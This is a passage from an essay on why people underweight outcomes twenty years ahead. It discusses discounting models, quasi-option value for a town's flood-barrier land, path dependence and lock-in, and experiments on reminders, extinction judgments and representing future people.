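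A council should not simply add back the missing weight, because the shaded estimate is correct on average for anyone who has only that signal and that prior. Among events twenty years away that look worth 3 when someone imagines them, some really are worth 3 or more, but many are more ordinary events that the person happened to imagine too favourably, and the average true value is 1.67. At twenty years, the raw signal's average squared error is three times that of the shaded estimate and twice that of the prior mean alone. A representative who tried to correct for people's short sight by taking imagined values at face value would therefore do worse than one who relied on the prior mean.

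In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a driver is approaching a large pothole. Swerving early would lose the driver 2 units of utility and hitting the pothole would lose 4, so the driver ought to swerve. But hitting most potholes loses only about 1, and from a distance the driver's signal is so unreliable that D is 0.1. On average, such drivers expect to lose 1.3 by hitting the pothole, so they sensibly stay on course. A passenger with no better view should also advise staying on course, even though swerving would turn out better.

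Suppose a council's engineers can imagine the effects of a flood with a fifth of a resident's error variance, so that α is 0.02. At twenty years D is then 0.71, and the engineers perceive the harm of −1 as −0.43, which is too small but has the correct sign. The council is justified in departing from what residents think because its engineers can foresee the effects more accurately, not merely because it knows that residents are short-sighted.

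A council without engineers might improve its view by averaging what residents imagine. If ten residents make independent errors, averaging their signals cuts the error variance to a tenth and raises D at twenty years from 0.33 to 0.83. The council would have to ask for first impressions, because residents have already pulled their considered estimates towards the prior. If it averaged those estimates, the benefit worth 3 would still come out at around 1.67. Averaging also fails when residents share a mistake, such as all believing that the town could build the barrier at any time.

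*The Economics of Welfare* takes a similar position on governments. Pigou called the government a trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens, and wanted it to protect the future to some degree against "irrational discounting" caused by poor foresight. But he did not think it should make people treat present and future wealth as equally important, because nobody knows how production will develop and nations eventually die out.

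### Telling poor sight from impatience

Both causes can lead to the same choice, so a single choice isn't enough to tell them apart. A change of mind may not be enough either. Someone may prefer £110 in thirteen months to £100 in twelve, but a year later take the £100 immediately rather than wait another month for the £110. Economists often read this as a failure of self-control, but in Gabaix and Laibson's model it happens because near rewards are easier to judge.

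Gabaix and Laibson suggest using the effects of experience to distinguish the causes of discounting. Experience doesn't change a true time preference, but it reduces discounting that comes from foreseeing the future poorly. It can increase or decrease discounting that comes from doubt about whether a payment will arrive, since a merchant may discover that a customer is more or less reliable than expected. People who know that they lack self-control may also want to restrict their own future choices, like the fifty-year-old in the paper who deletes computer chess from his iPad, while people who only foresee the future poorly have no reason to do so.

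Some of the evidence they cite fits well with the explanation that people see distant outcomes poorly. Monkeys choosing between rewards in an abstract computer task behaved as if they discounted at 10% a second, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with equivalent timing. People's measured discount rates in one area of life correlate only weakly with their rates in another, which would be odd if each person had a single underlying rate. Experiments that make later consequences visible test this explanation more directly.

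The learning test has a gap that matters for Seed's argument. Gabaix and Laibson's comparison takes underlying preferences as fixed, so it cannot distinguish a corrected mistake from a new preference. Suppose a resident gives the children of 2046 more weight after visiting a flooded school. The visit may have shown her how bad a flood is, in which case her earlier neglect was a mistake about the facts. Or it may have made her care more about children she had never thought of, which would be a new preference.

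It is also hard to tell how much of people's neglect of distant outcomes comes from seeing them poorly. Suppose a resident discounts at the Treasury's 3.5% a year, which halves the weight of an outcome twenty years away, and also sees that outcome as poorly as the person in the table, with a prior mean of zero. The two effects multiply, leaving a sixth of the weight, or 17%. An observer who attributed the whole reduction to impatience would infer a discount rate of about 9.4% a year, much of the way from 3.5% to the 12% that would cut the weight to a tenth. Perfect sight would raise the weight from 17% to 50%, while removing the half a percentage point of pure time preference in the Treasury's rate would raise it only to 18%.

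These figures support Seed's claim that people neglect the future mostly because they see it badly, but they depend on an α of 0.1, which Gabaix and Laibson chose for illustration. If α were 0.02, seeing the future badly would reduce its weight less than the Treasury's ordinary reasons do, so it would not be the main cause of the neglect.

### Errors of calculation

People can misjudge the value of a delayed benefit even when they know exactly how large it is. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether such mistakes explain hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in experiments with money in which people seem very impatient over short delays and much less impatient, per year, over long ones. In the standard model, people discount the future at a constant annual rate. Many economists have attributed the hyperbolic pattern to a special kind of time preference.

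The experiment paired each choice about delay with a "mirror" that involved no delay. In a delay task, a participant might compare $50 in twelve months with a list of smaller amounts available today. In the mirror task, the same participant would compare those smaller amounts with $50 that the experimenters would shrink by 4% twelve times and pay immediately. That payment is worth $50 multiplied by 0.96 twelve times, or about $31, regardless of how patient the participant is. Five hundred people completed eighteen tasks of each type, and the experimenters randomised which type came first.

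The hyperbolic pattern appeared in both the delay tasks and the mirror tasks. In the mirror tasks, participants undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and greatly overvalued payments that shrank many times. In the delay tasks, the annual impatience implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. The equivalent figure in the mirror tasks fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra steps, although the correct figure never changes. People who gave high valuations in one type of task also tended to do so in the other. After Enke and colleagues removed differences between questions, the correlation was 0.34, which leaves almost nine tenths of the variation in delay choices unexplained. That correlation is still high for this field, and close to the correlation between people's answers to identical delay questions several months apart.

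This result is awkward for Seed because the participants' errors on long sequences made them overvalue the future, so correcting people's errors would not always help the 2040s. In a separate group of 645 people, those who doubted their own answers were less patient than confident participants over short delays and more patient over long ones. Böhm-Bawerk had similarly remarked that people may see little or no difference between a distant enjoyment and an even more distant one. Someone who overlooks the difference between seven years and twenty will give the twentieth year more weight than their own discount rate implies.

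The experimenters chose 4% a month because it matched the rate they estimated from real delay choices. At that rate, $50 in seven years is worth $1.62 today, and in twenty years less than a cent. If a person truly discounted at 4% a month, their concern for the 2040s would have come from miscalculating, and they would lose almost all of it once they learned to calculate properly.

They could also revise the rate. Someone who learns that 4% a month reduces a benefit in 2046 to practically nothing may find this absurd and decide that they were too impatient about next month. There is some evidence for this: participants undervalued even payments that shrank only a few times, so their short-run choices probably exaggerated their impatience. Like Nora, they have two ways to resolve the conflict, and they can't choose between them by arithmetic alone. But not all of the impatience was error. Participants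 became somewhat more patient when the experimenters moved both payments several months into the future, and neither the mirrors nor people's doubts about their answers explained the change. Some people seem to be truly attracted to getting things now, which could count against any precaution that requires an immediate sacrifice.

The study is a limited guide to the 2040s because the delay choices in the paired tasks were hypothetical and the longest delay was seven years. Every participant also knew what $50 was worth, whereas Nora's difficulty was not knowing what the town would lose. Enke and colleagues say that models such as Gabaix and Laibson's need to be reinterpreted, because the pattern appears even when no time passes. That is a fair point about money, but it doesn't show that people can picture a flood in 2046 as easily as one next week.

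Other researchers have questioned mirror tasks in general. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) re-examined a study in which Oprea had paired lotteries with riskless mirrors. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Those who made none mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still treated the lotteries as psychologists would expect. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn explained how confusion could produce both the pattern and the correlation, since people who answer carelessly tend to answer near the middle of the scale. Oprea replied that the critics' result depended on their use of medians, and that medians represent participants' errors poorly.

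The dispute is about lotteries, but the same worry applies to delays. Enke and colleagues' lists of smaller amounts ran from the full payment down to $2. After 84 steps, $50 shrinks to $1.62, less than anything on the list, so a participant who makes a mistake can only overvalue it. After one step it is worth $48, near the top of the list, so a participant who makes a mistake will usually undervalue it. Careless answers would therefore look like hyperbolic discounting.

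This barely weakens the claim that errors cause the pattern, because carelessness also causes errors. But it weakens the inference that people overvalue the distant future in ordinary life, where they aren't given a list and so their answers can't drift towards its middle. A representative still cannot assume that every mistake makes people care too little about the 2040s, and would need to know an error's direction before correcting it.

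## How present choices limit what is possible in twenty years

Seed's explanation for why people neglect the 2040s can be right only if present choices limit what can happen then. If residents would face the same options in 2046 whatever they did now, they would miss nothing by ignoring that year. But in Nora's town, once houses stand on the strip of land, there will be nowhere to put a flood barrier. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it gives up, and for building the houses, that alternative may be the barrier.

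Even specialists used to overlook losses of this kind. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972), the environmental economist Anthony Fisher complained that economists had written a great deal about the costs and benefits of water projects since the 1930s, but almost nothing about the wild places these projects destroy.

### How a choice can bind later people

Some choices cause serious losses that people can't make good at a bearable cost in the time that matters. "Irreversible" is more useful as a word for these losses than for every choice that can't be undone. In a trivial sense, all choices are irreversible. As Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, someone who plays tennis instead of working will never get that afternoon back. Even for serious losses, reversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter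 on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that farmers clear, which may grow back and look much the same but have a different ecology.

A religion can disappear too. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade lasted until 1229 and killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Will MacAskill uses this example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how long the effects of present choices might last. A bishop in 1350 who decided the crusade had been a mistake could have stopped persecuting heretics but could not have revived the Cathar church.

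Railways and sewers constrain later people, but not completely. Their builders cannot recover the money they spent, so later people compare the modest cost of using what exists with the full cost of replacing it. An early choice can therefore determine a later one even if a rival design is better, which is an example of path dependence. In 1835 Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose rails seven feet apart for the Great Western Railway, while most British engineers used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that came from colliery wagonways. Brunel's engines did better in official speed trials in 1845, but the narrower gauge already had several times as much track, and in 1846 Parliament required most new passenger lines to use it. The Great Western converted its last broad-gauge track in 1892.

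Institutions can include rules that protect them from later majorities. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 gave every state two senators and added that no amendment may take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, which small states have strong reason to refuse. The rule still holds, although California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming.

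Houses on the strip would constrain the town much as Brunel's track constrained his company. A council in 2046 could buy and demolish the houses, but it would pay many times the price of the empty land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Someone who sees a constraint like this still has to decide how much to give up to avoid it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem using a redwood forest that could be opened to clear-cut logging or kept for recreation. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used a ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The average leaves out the extra value of keeping a choice open when one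 will learn something before having to decide, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

Suppose Nora's town has bought the strip. If it builds houses now, it gains 100. If it waits twenty years, it can build houses for a gain of 80 or preserve the land for a barrier. Preserving the land will be worth 160 if the sea rises quickly and nothing if the sea hardly rises. The two outcomes are equally likely, and by 2046 the town will know which has happened.

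One official ignores what the town will learn about the sea. In 2046 building will be worth 80, and preserving the land will be worth 80 on average, so this official values waiting at 80 and builds now for a gain of 100. A second official uses the same values and probabilities but realises that the town will be able to choose after it has found out about the sea. If the sea hardly rises, the town will build houses and gain 80. If the sea rises quickly, the town will preserve the land and gain 160. Waiting is therefore worth the average of 80 and 160, which is 120, so this official waits.

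In symbols, let *b* be the value of building later and *p* the uncertain value of preserving. Quasi-option value is then

E[max(b, p)] − max(b, E[p])

where E stands for the average over everything that may happen. In the example it is 120 − 80, or 40. It can never be negative, because someone who learns something can always ignore it and choose as they would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, acknowledged that using averages instead "may seem irrational", but that generations of cost-benefit analysts had done it, including himself.

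Under the decision rule in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), the town should build now only if the gain over never building exceeds the quasi-option value plus what Traeger calls the simple option value. The simple option value is what the chance to build later would be worth if the town learned nothing in the meantime. Building now is worth 100 and never building is worth 80 on average, so the gain is 20. The simple option value is zero, because building later is no better on average than preserving. The quasi-option value is 40, which is more than the gain, so the town should wait. The OECD chapter instead measures quasi-option value against the better of the two immediate commitments, which would make it 120 − 100, or 20, but the advice is still to wait.

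Learning is valuable only if it could change the decision. If preserving the land would turn out to be worth either 10 or 70, the town would build in 2046 in both cases, so it would gain nothing by finding out which. Twenty years of measurements would also be useless if they left the town as ignorant as before. Suppose the town will know about the sea in time with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 80 + 40*q*, and it beats building now only if *q* is more than one half. Herd's observation that experts on AI still disagree after years of study is a reason to expect a low *q* for choices about AI.

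People seem to follow this logic when they know they will learn more. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that participants who expected more information before their later choices took more reversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts.

There are few estimates of how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them, but this mattered considerably less than how the analysts valued the forests' growing scarcity and benefits to other countries. A 2008 survey of 158 people about Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. It compared paying for cleaner water now with putting off the decision for a year to learn more about what the improvement would be worth. The chance to learn was worth more than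 three quarters of the average amount people would pay. This complicates the expectation that people will do more for the future once they see their options, because they may see that they can wait before paying for a lasting improvement.

### Discounting can reverse the result again

The second official treated a gain of 120 in 2046 as if it were worth 120 today. If the official discounts at an annual rate *r*, waiting is worth 120 / (1 + r)^20, which equals 100 when *r* is about 0.9%. Above that rate, building now is better.

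| Annual rate | Waiting, ignoring the learning | Waiting, counting the learning | Better choice, counting the learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 120 | Wait |
| 0.5% | 72 | 109 | Wait |
| 2% | 54 | 81 | Build now |
| 3.5% | 40 | 60 | Build now |

An official who discounts at 2% may understand every option, correctly expect to learn about the sea, and still put houses on the strip. At the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5%, the official would build even if the sea were certain to rise quickly, because a gain of 160 in twenty years would count for only 80 today. The official would wait if the rate were only the 0.5% that the Treasury uses for pure time preference. Seeing the options therefore changes the choice only if the person also gives later years enough weight.

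The 0.9% figure assumes that the full value of the houses arrives today, although people live in houses for decades. If half of the 100 arrived in 2046, discounting would reduce that half too, and waiting would remain the better choice up to a discount rate of about 1.7%.

### Effects that fade and mistakes that people correct

Many choices constrain later people much less than they first seem to. In 1919 the United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment, the hardest form of law to undo, but it repealed the ban in 1933. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade without correction once people stop sustaining them from effects that people could undo if they tried. It also warns that delaying an action often reduces its benefits and may mean missing the only opportunity to take it.

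Longtermists face a more general version of this objection, that the effects of present actions "wash out" over a long enough time. MacAskill's essay for Forethought accepts that an answer requires effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful part of civilisation's future, and that predictably change its expected value. Little in history clearly meets all three conditions, but MacAskill expects advanced AI to remove some of the causes of change. Rulers die, for example, and cannot choose their successors' values. A dominant government could instead give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, keep copies in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill adds that the government could reach permanence in steps, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more.

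The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think this underestimates markets and democracy. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they note that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. Trade moves resources to people who can make better use of them, high prices encourage substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. Democracies also correct political mistakes even when voters can't identify the best policy, because voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. Goldstein and Salib add that the leading argument for lock-in assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights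 all make it harder to create one.

History favours Goldstein and Salib, but every ruler so far has needed other people's cooperation and eventually died. MacAskill argues that these conditions may end, so past corrections are weaker evidence than they look. Goldstein and Salib do not expect liberal institutions to survive unchanged. They warn that if AI systems could vote, someone with enough computing power could create voters and in effect buy an election. The two sides disagree mainly about whether any group could become strong enough to stop others from correcting it.

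Seed's argument needs much less persistence than MacAskill's, since an effect only has to last until the 2040s. Correction can take longer than that. The US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, forty-one years after Rockefeller founded it. Correction is also possible only if the alternative still exists. Voters in 2046 can dismiss the council that put houses on the strip, but the houses will still be there. If there is a substitute, such as higher ground for the school, voters are better off, and the original choice constrained them less than it seemed to.

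A choice may also have large and lasting effects in an unknown direction. Sunstein shows how this complicates climate policy. Greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early and keep the option of limiting the damage. But a country that replaces its power stations cannot get the money back, and it may come to rely on nuclear energy, which has its own irreversible risks. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility are reasons to spend less on cuts for now. Sunstein disagrees because he thinks the irreversible losses from warming are large enough to justify the irreversible spending. His conclusion depends on a judgment about the size of the losses on each side, which does not follow from the theory of quasi-option value. In Nora's town, money spent on the flood barrier could not be recovered either, which is a further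 reason to buy the strip before deciding what to build.

### What a resident would have to know

Premise 2 applies to the vote on the strip only if a resident ignores 2046 because they don't know certain facts. These are that houses on the strip would make a barrier impossible or far more expensive by then, that the town will have no cheap substitute, that it may well want a barrier, and that it will probably know more about the sea before it has to decide. The resident also needs a rough idea of what the town gives up by leaving the land empty. If they already know all this and still don't care about 2046, their neglect has another cause.

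The resident does not need a precise forecast. In the example without discounting, waiting is better whenever the probability that the sea will rise quickly exceeds 25%, so an engineer who puts it at 30% and another who puts it at 70% should both advise the town to wait. Their disagreement matters if the resident discounts a little. At 0.5% a year the threshold is 38%, so only the second engineer would advise waiting. At 2% it is 86%, and both would advise building now.

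Many other votes hardly limit what people can do later. If the council proposes to repaint the pier, a later council can repaint it again in any year, so a resident who votes without thinking about 2046 overlooks nothing.

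## Experiments: does seeing the consequences change the choice?

Seed predicts that people who saw how their present choices limit the 2040s would give those years more weight. Psychologists can test this on a small scale by offering two groups the same choice and pointing out the later consequences to only one of them. Random assignment gives the groups roughly the same initial preferences, so if they choose very differently, the cause is probably that one group was shown the consequences.

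### How far ahead people look

Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. The word "future" made them think of a time 15 years away on average, with a median of 10. Their ability to imagine the future faded at around 15 to 20 years. They thought about the future less than about the present, but worried about it more.

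The survey supports part of premise 1, since people are unlikely to give much weight to years they rarely think about. But respondents' worry is some evidence against Herd's view that people barely care about later years, since people with no concern for those years would have no reason to worry about them. Worrying requires no sacrifice, though, so the survey can't show what respondents would give up for those years. Respondents who imagined the future clearly also tended to be more optimistic about it. Picturing the future clearly may make people hopeful, or people may avoid picturing a future they expect to be bad.

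How far ahead people think depends partly on the subject. In *Does episodic future thinking differ when considering the future of the natural environment?*, Milfont, Cuttance-Dunne and Ellis asked 212 American adults in spring 2024 how far ahead they usually think. One group answered about the future in general, another about the natural environment and a third about work. In all three groups, the most common answer was one to five years. But seven of the 69 people in the environment group chose more than thirty years, compared with one person in each of the other groups.

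Milfont and colleagues then asked participants what they intended to do for the environment. The three groups gave similar answers, so looking further ahead did not by itself make people plan to do more. This is only a weak test of premise 3, because nobody had told the participants what any action would achieve by then. Seed claims that people need to see their options, and a longer horizon without them would not be enough.

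### Reminders about money

Researchers often measure patience by asking people to choose between, say, $100 today and $150 in a year. In 2008 Magen, Dweck and Gross reworded such offers as "$100 today and $0 in one year" or "$0 today and $150 in one year". The zeros add nothing that a reader couldn't work out, yet people who saw them chose the later payment more often. Psychologists call this the hidden-zero effect. *The Beauty of the Zero* reports new tests on 2,440 people, in which the effect was 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.84 in the original. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average.)

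*The Value of Nothing* (Read, Olivola and Hardisty, 2016) tested the two zeros separately. In the main part of its first study, 565 British adults made fifteen hypothetical choices between a few pounds today and a slightly larger sum after a wait of one to twenty weeks. They chose the later payment 52% of the time when the options showed no zeros and 65% when they showed both. The whole increase came from adding a later "£0" to the payment available today, while adding "£0 today" to the later payment made no difference. Another group saw both zeros assigned to a date halfway through the wait, where they drew attention to neither loss, and was no more patient than people who saw none.

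Read and colleagues favour the explanation that people readily notice what they give up by waiting, but pay less attention to what they give up by not waiting, which is the opportunity cost of taking something now. If so, this is premise 2 on a very small scale. It also widens the premise, because people can apparently fail to weigh a consequence that they have just read about. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, people judge a distant benefit badly because they can't tell how large it is, but here the participants had all the information, since the experimenters had printed the amount on the screen.

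The effect survived several changes of method. It appeared when Read and colleagues wrote "nothing" instead of "£0", when they used a full sentence as the reminder, and when people chose which of two bills to pay. It also appeared when they paid 301 Stanford students in gift certificates according to their choices, though patience increased by only 8 percentage points. The increase averaged 14 points across the eight studies. To check that they had not published only their best results, they pooled the studies they had left out, which covered 2,324 people, and found an increase of 10 points.

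The students also took longer to decide when they saw the later zero, 4.8 seconds on average compared with 3.8 seconds when they saw no zeros. Read and colleagues take this as a sign that the zero gave the students something new to consider. They acknowledge that people may instead have already known what they were giving up but cared about it more once they read it. That would also explain the extra time, because it would make the decision harder.

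Shen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Can asymmetric subjective opportunity cost effect explain impatience in intertemporal choice?*, repeated the first study with 1,730 people in China. Adding the later zero raised patient choices from 31% to 42%. But when both payments were postponed by 100 days, people chose the larger one about half the time with or without the zero. Shen and colleagues had expected the effect to weaken once most people already favoured the later payment. That explanation fits poorly, since about half of the people could still have switched to the later payment. The zero may instead work mainly by countering the attraction of getting money today. But Read and colleagues had found a large effect among 281 British adults whether or not the earlier payment was immediate.

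The disagreement affects how far the result applies to public decisions. A council that must pay for a flood barrier this year faces the kind of choice in which the reminder has repeatedly worked. If the council is deciding now on a barrier it would start paying for in five years, the evidence on whether the reminder works is mixed.

Reminders about opportunity costs have also had smaller effects in later research than in the experiment that made them well known. In 2009, Shane Frederick and colleagues asked people whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was described as not buying it, 75% said yes. When it was described as keeping the money for other purchases, 55% did. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments of this kind, including some on healthcare spending and charitable giving. The average effect was 0.22 standard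 deviations, which they estimated would turn an even split into about 60 to 40. Without the 2009 experiments, the effect was 0.16, which would turn an even split into about 57 to 43. They also found signs that researchers had not published some weak or contrary results, but these signs disappeared once they removed the 2009 experiments.

### Who responds to a reminder

In *To Know and to Care*, Bartels and Urminsky (2015) argue that to cut their spending, people must both consider the long-term implications of a purchase and value their own future. People value their future more when they feel connected to their future selves, that is, when they expect to keep the psychological traits that make them who they are. Pointing out the trade-off between spending now and spending later reduced spending mainly among people who already cared about their future selves.

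This supports the modest reading of premise 3, in which people already care about later years. It also limits the premise, because someone who doesn't care about them could see the trade-off perfectly and still keep spending.

Read and colleagues report that Wu and He, who had tested the separate zeros earlier in China, found a much weaker effect among people naturally inclined to think about the future. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two are compatible if thinking about the future and valuing it are separate traits. A reminder would then do little for people who already consider later consequences or who don't value them. It should work best on people who value the future but seldom think about it, who are the people Seed describes.

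Two of the unpublished experiments fit this account. Read and colleagues offered the same reward at two dates, such as one chocolate now or in an hour, and reminders generally had no effect. The later reward was no larger, so people who chose the earlier one had no larger benefit to overlook. If reminders reduced pure time preference, they should have worked here too. The experimenters warn that a null result is hard to interpret, and few people have any reason to prefer the later chocolate. Still, the result suggests that reminders make people notice that the later reward is larger, and leaves open how much they mind waiting for it.

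Psychologists also try to make people more patient by asking them to imagine events in their own future in detail, which they call episodic future thinking. According to Milfont and colleagues, Ye and colleagues (2022) linked it to less discounting. This is close to the vividness that Seed wants, but its effect is harder to interpret than that of a reminder. A person who pictures a birthday party next summer learns nothing about what £100 will buy by then. If they then choose to wait for the £100, they may have corrected an oversight or come to care more, like the resident who visited a flooded school.

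### When people believe they can affect an outcome

A resident may ignore the floods of 2046 because they think nothing they do will make a difference. To test whether a belief like this affects how much people care about an event, experimenters need to change people's influence over the event while keeping the event the same. Latham and colleagues did this with past events in *Future bias in action*. Most people would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, even if the past one was somewhat worse. One explanation is that nobody can change the past, so there is little point in caring about it.

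Participants imagined that aliens had given them thousands of electric shocks over several days. In one version, they could accept a final shock before going home. The aliens had a time machine and would learn of the decision in advance. They would have given 10,000 earlier shocks to someone who was going to accept and 10,100 to someone who was going to refuse, so accepting one shock would prevent a hundred earlier ones. In the other version, participants had no influence over which of these two schedules they were on, and could only say which they hoped for or thought better.

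Among people who judged which outcome was better, 66% favoured the extra hundred past shocks when they had no influence, but only 40% did when they could choose. Among those who said what they themselves would hope for or choose, the figure fell from 69% to 60%. Influence seems to have changed people's judgments about what was better more than their expectations of what they would do, though with about ninety people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it supports Seed's proposal that representatives follow the preferences people would endorse.

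These results support the part of premise 2 that concerns influence. People gave a distant pain more weight when they could do something about it, even though the pain was the same. But 60% still said they would refuse the final shock, so lack of influence can't be the whole reason for caring less about the past. Latham and colleagues also excluded 719 of the 1,462 participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question. The two versions used different questions, so the people who remained in each may have differed in other ways. The past is also an imperfect stand-in for the 2040s, since residents know that people can affect the future and doubt only their own power to do so.

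### Lives saved now or later

Public decisions often benefit people other than those who pay for them. Maureen Cropper and colleagues reported in 1994 on surveys of about 3,000 American households, in which the median respondent valued saving one life today as much as saving six in 25 years. This implies a discount rate of 7.4% a year, which gives a life saved in twenty years 24% of the weight of one saved today. In 2003 Shane Frederick showed that the result depends heavily on how people are asked. They appeared to discount future lives steeply under some methods and hardly at all under others. Such surveys are therefore poor evidence for premise 1. They may also show that many people have no settled view about lives in the distant future until someone asks.

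Read and colleagues tested reminders on choices like these in their eighth study, with 318 university students in the United States and Canada. The table shows the share who chose the later benefit in the five public policy scenarios.

| Choice | No reminder | Reminder of what waiting gives up | Reminder of what acting now gives up | Both reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 lives now or 200 in 25 years | 28% | 36% | 63% | 42% |
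| Save 11 lives in 2016 or 13 in 2017 | 51% | 48% | 65% | 60% |
| Cleaner air for 21 days now or 25 days in a year | 20% | 36% | 42% | 43% |
| Better public transport for 60 days now or 68 days in a year | 24% | 38% | 36% | 50% |
| 11 extra pollution-free days in 2016 or 13 in 2017 | 42% | 42% | 48% | 44% |

The test in the first row is the closest to a twenty-year choice. Students chose between a programme that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 200 lives in 25 years. The later programme is worthwhile for anyone who discounts lives at less than 2.8% a year, and at that rate an outcome twenty years away keeps 57% of its weight. Without a reminder, 28% of the students chose the later programme. When the experimenters added that the immediate programme would "save no lives 25 years from now", 63% chose it over the immediate one.

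That large change from a few words exaggerates the support for premise 3. A person who sees all their options sees what each of them gives up, so the better guide is the last column, where students read both reminders. The share choosing the later programme rose from 28% to 42%, but with about eighty students in each group, that could be due to chance. It is unclear why the second reminder undid so much of the effect, because on its own it did not make students less patient. In the first study about money, people who saw both zeros were as patient as those who saw only the later zero.

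The reminder may also have changed what students believed. A person who takes £5.50 today instead of £7.50 in 61 days gets nothing more from that offer later. But a government that saves 100 lives now might be able to start another programme in twenty years, and a student could reasonably have assumed that it would. The words "save no lives 25 years from now" make this seem less likely. Some students may therefore have changed their minds because they now believed the choice was final. This would be good evidence for Seed if the choice really were final, but if later governments could act too, the reminder would have misled the students.

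### Extinction and a promised utopia

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether attention to the long run changes people's judgments about humanity as a whole. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order from best to worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who thinks mainly of the deaths will choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. The second difference is greater only if extinction is uniquely bad, for example because humanity can recover from losing 80% of people but has no future after extinction.

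Some of the 1,251 British participants answered the question without any prompt. Others first read a short text asking them to remember the long-term consequences and saying that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, but none if everyone died. A third group read that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the first and third versions with Oxford students and with people who regarded reducing human extinction risk as their most important cause.

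| Sample | No prompt | Long-term consequences pointed out | Utopia described |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People focused on preventing extinction | 86% | not tested | 95% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, excluding those who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. Counting everyone who answered lowers the British figures to 19%, 39% and 67%, and the American figures to 16%, 33% and 60%. The pattern is the same, so the exclusions do not explain it.

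The text about long-term consequences gave participants little new information, since anyone could work out that an extinct species has no future. It probably worked mainly by drawing attention to that fact, so it is a fair test of premise 3 over a period much longer than twenty years. The share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries, but at least half of those in the table still did not find it uniquely bad after reading the text. Some of the increase may also be compliance. The experimenters asked participants to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, with the last three words in bold, and some may have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

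The utopia text, by contrast, stipulates that survivors would abolish war and depression. Nobody knows that they would, so the responses show how people would judge extinction if that future were certain, rather than how they judge it when better informed. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so the text described a much better future than people expected. In Britain, about half of the total increase from 23% to 77% came when this assumption was added.

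Stipulating a utopia is useful because the result shows that people care about how good the future will be as well as how many people die now. In the survey, those who expected a better future also thought extinction worse. But a representative may use the 77% figure only if a utopia is the likely result of survival. Otherwise the representative would be acting on preferences people would have if they were misinformed. This is a problem for Seed's proposal to describe a utopia to listeners. An honest description would have to include the utopia's probability and some of the worse futures. The figure for people who heard that description might be closer to the 50% found among people who had only considered the long term, or even lower if the worse futures seemed likely enough.

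Some participants saw another version of the question, in which the catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed no one. The text said nothing about a long future, yet 47% of the British participants found the total catastrophe uniquely bad, almost as many as after the prompt about long-term consequences. People may have thought more about the future because there were no deaths to draw their attention. But in the United States the figure was 29%, not clearly different from the 19% who gave that answer without a prompt, so this explanation needs more support.

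Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that careful reflection may lead people to this view. The result mildly supports premise 3, but these people may also differ from others in education or interests. To test whether reflection makes the difference, an experimenter would have to get the same people to reflect more and see whether they changed their minds.

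### Speaking for people in the future

Some experimenters have asked participants to represent future people instead of just reminding them about the future. In Japan, Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues (2017) had small groups negotiate whether to take more money at the expense of later groups. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for those later groups. Participants chose the sustainable option 60% of the time with such a member and 28% of the time without one.

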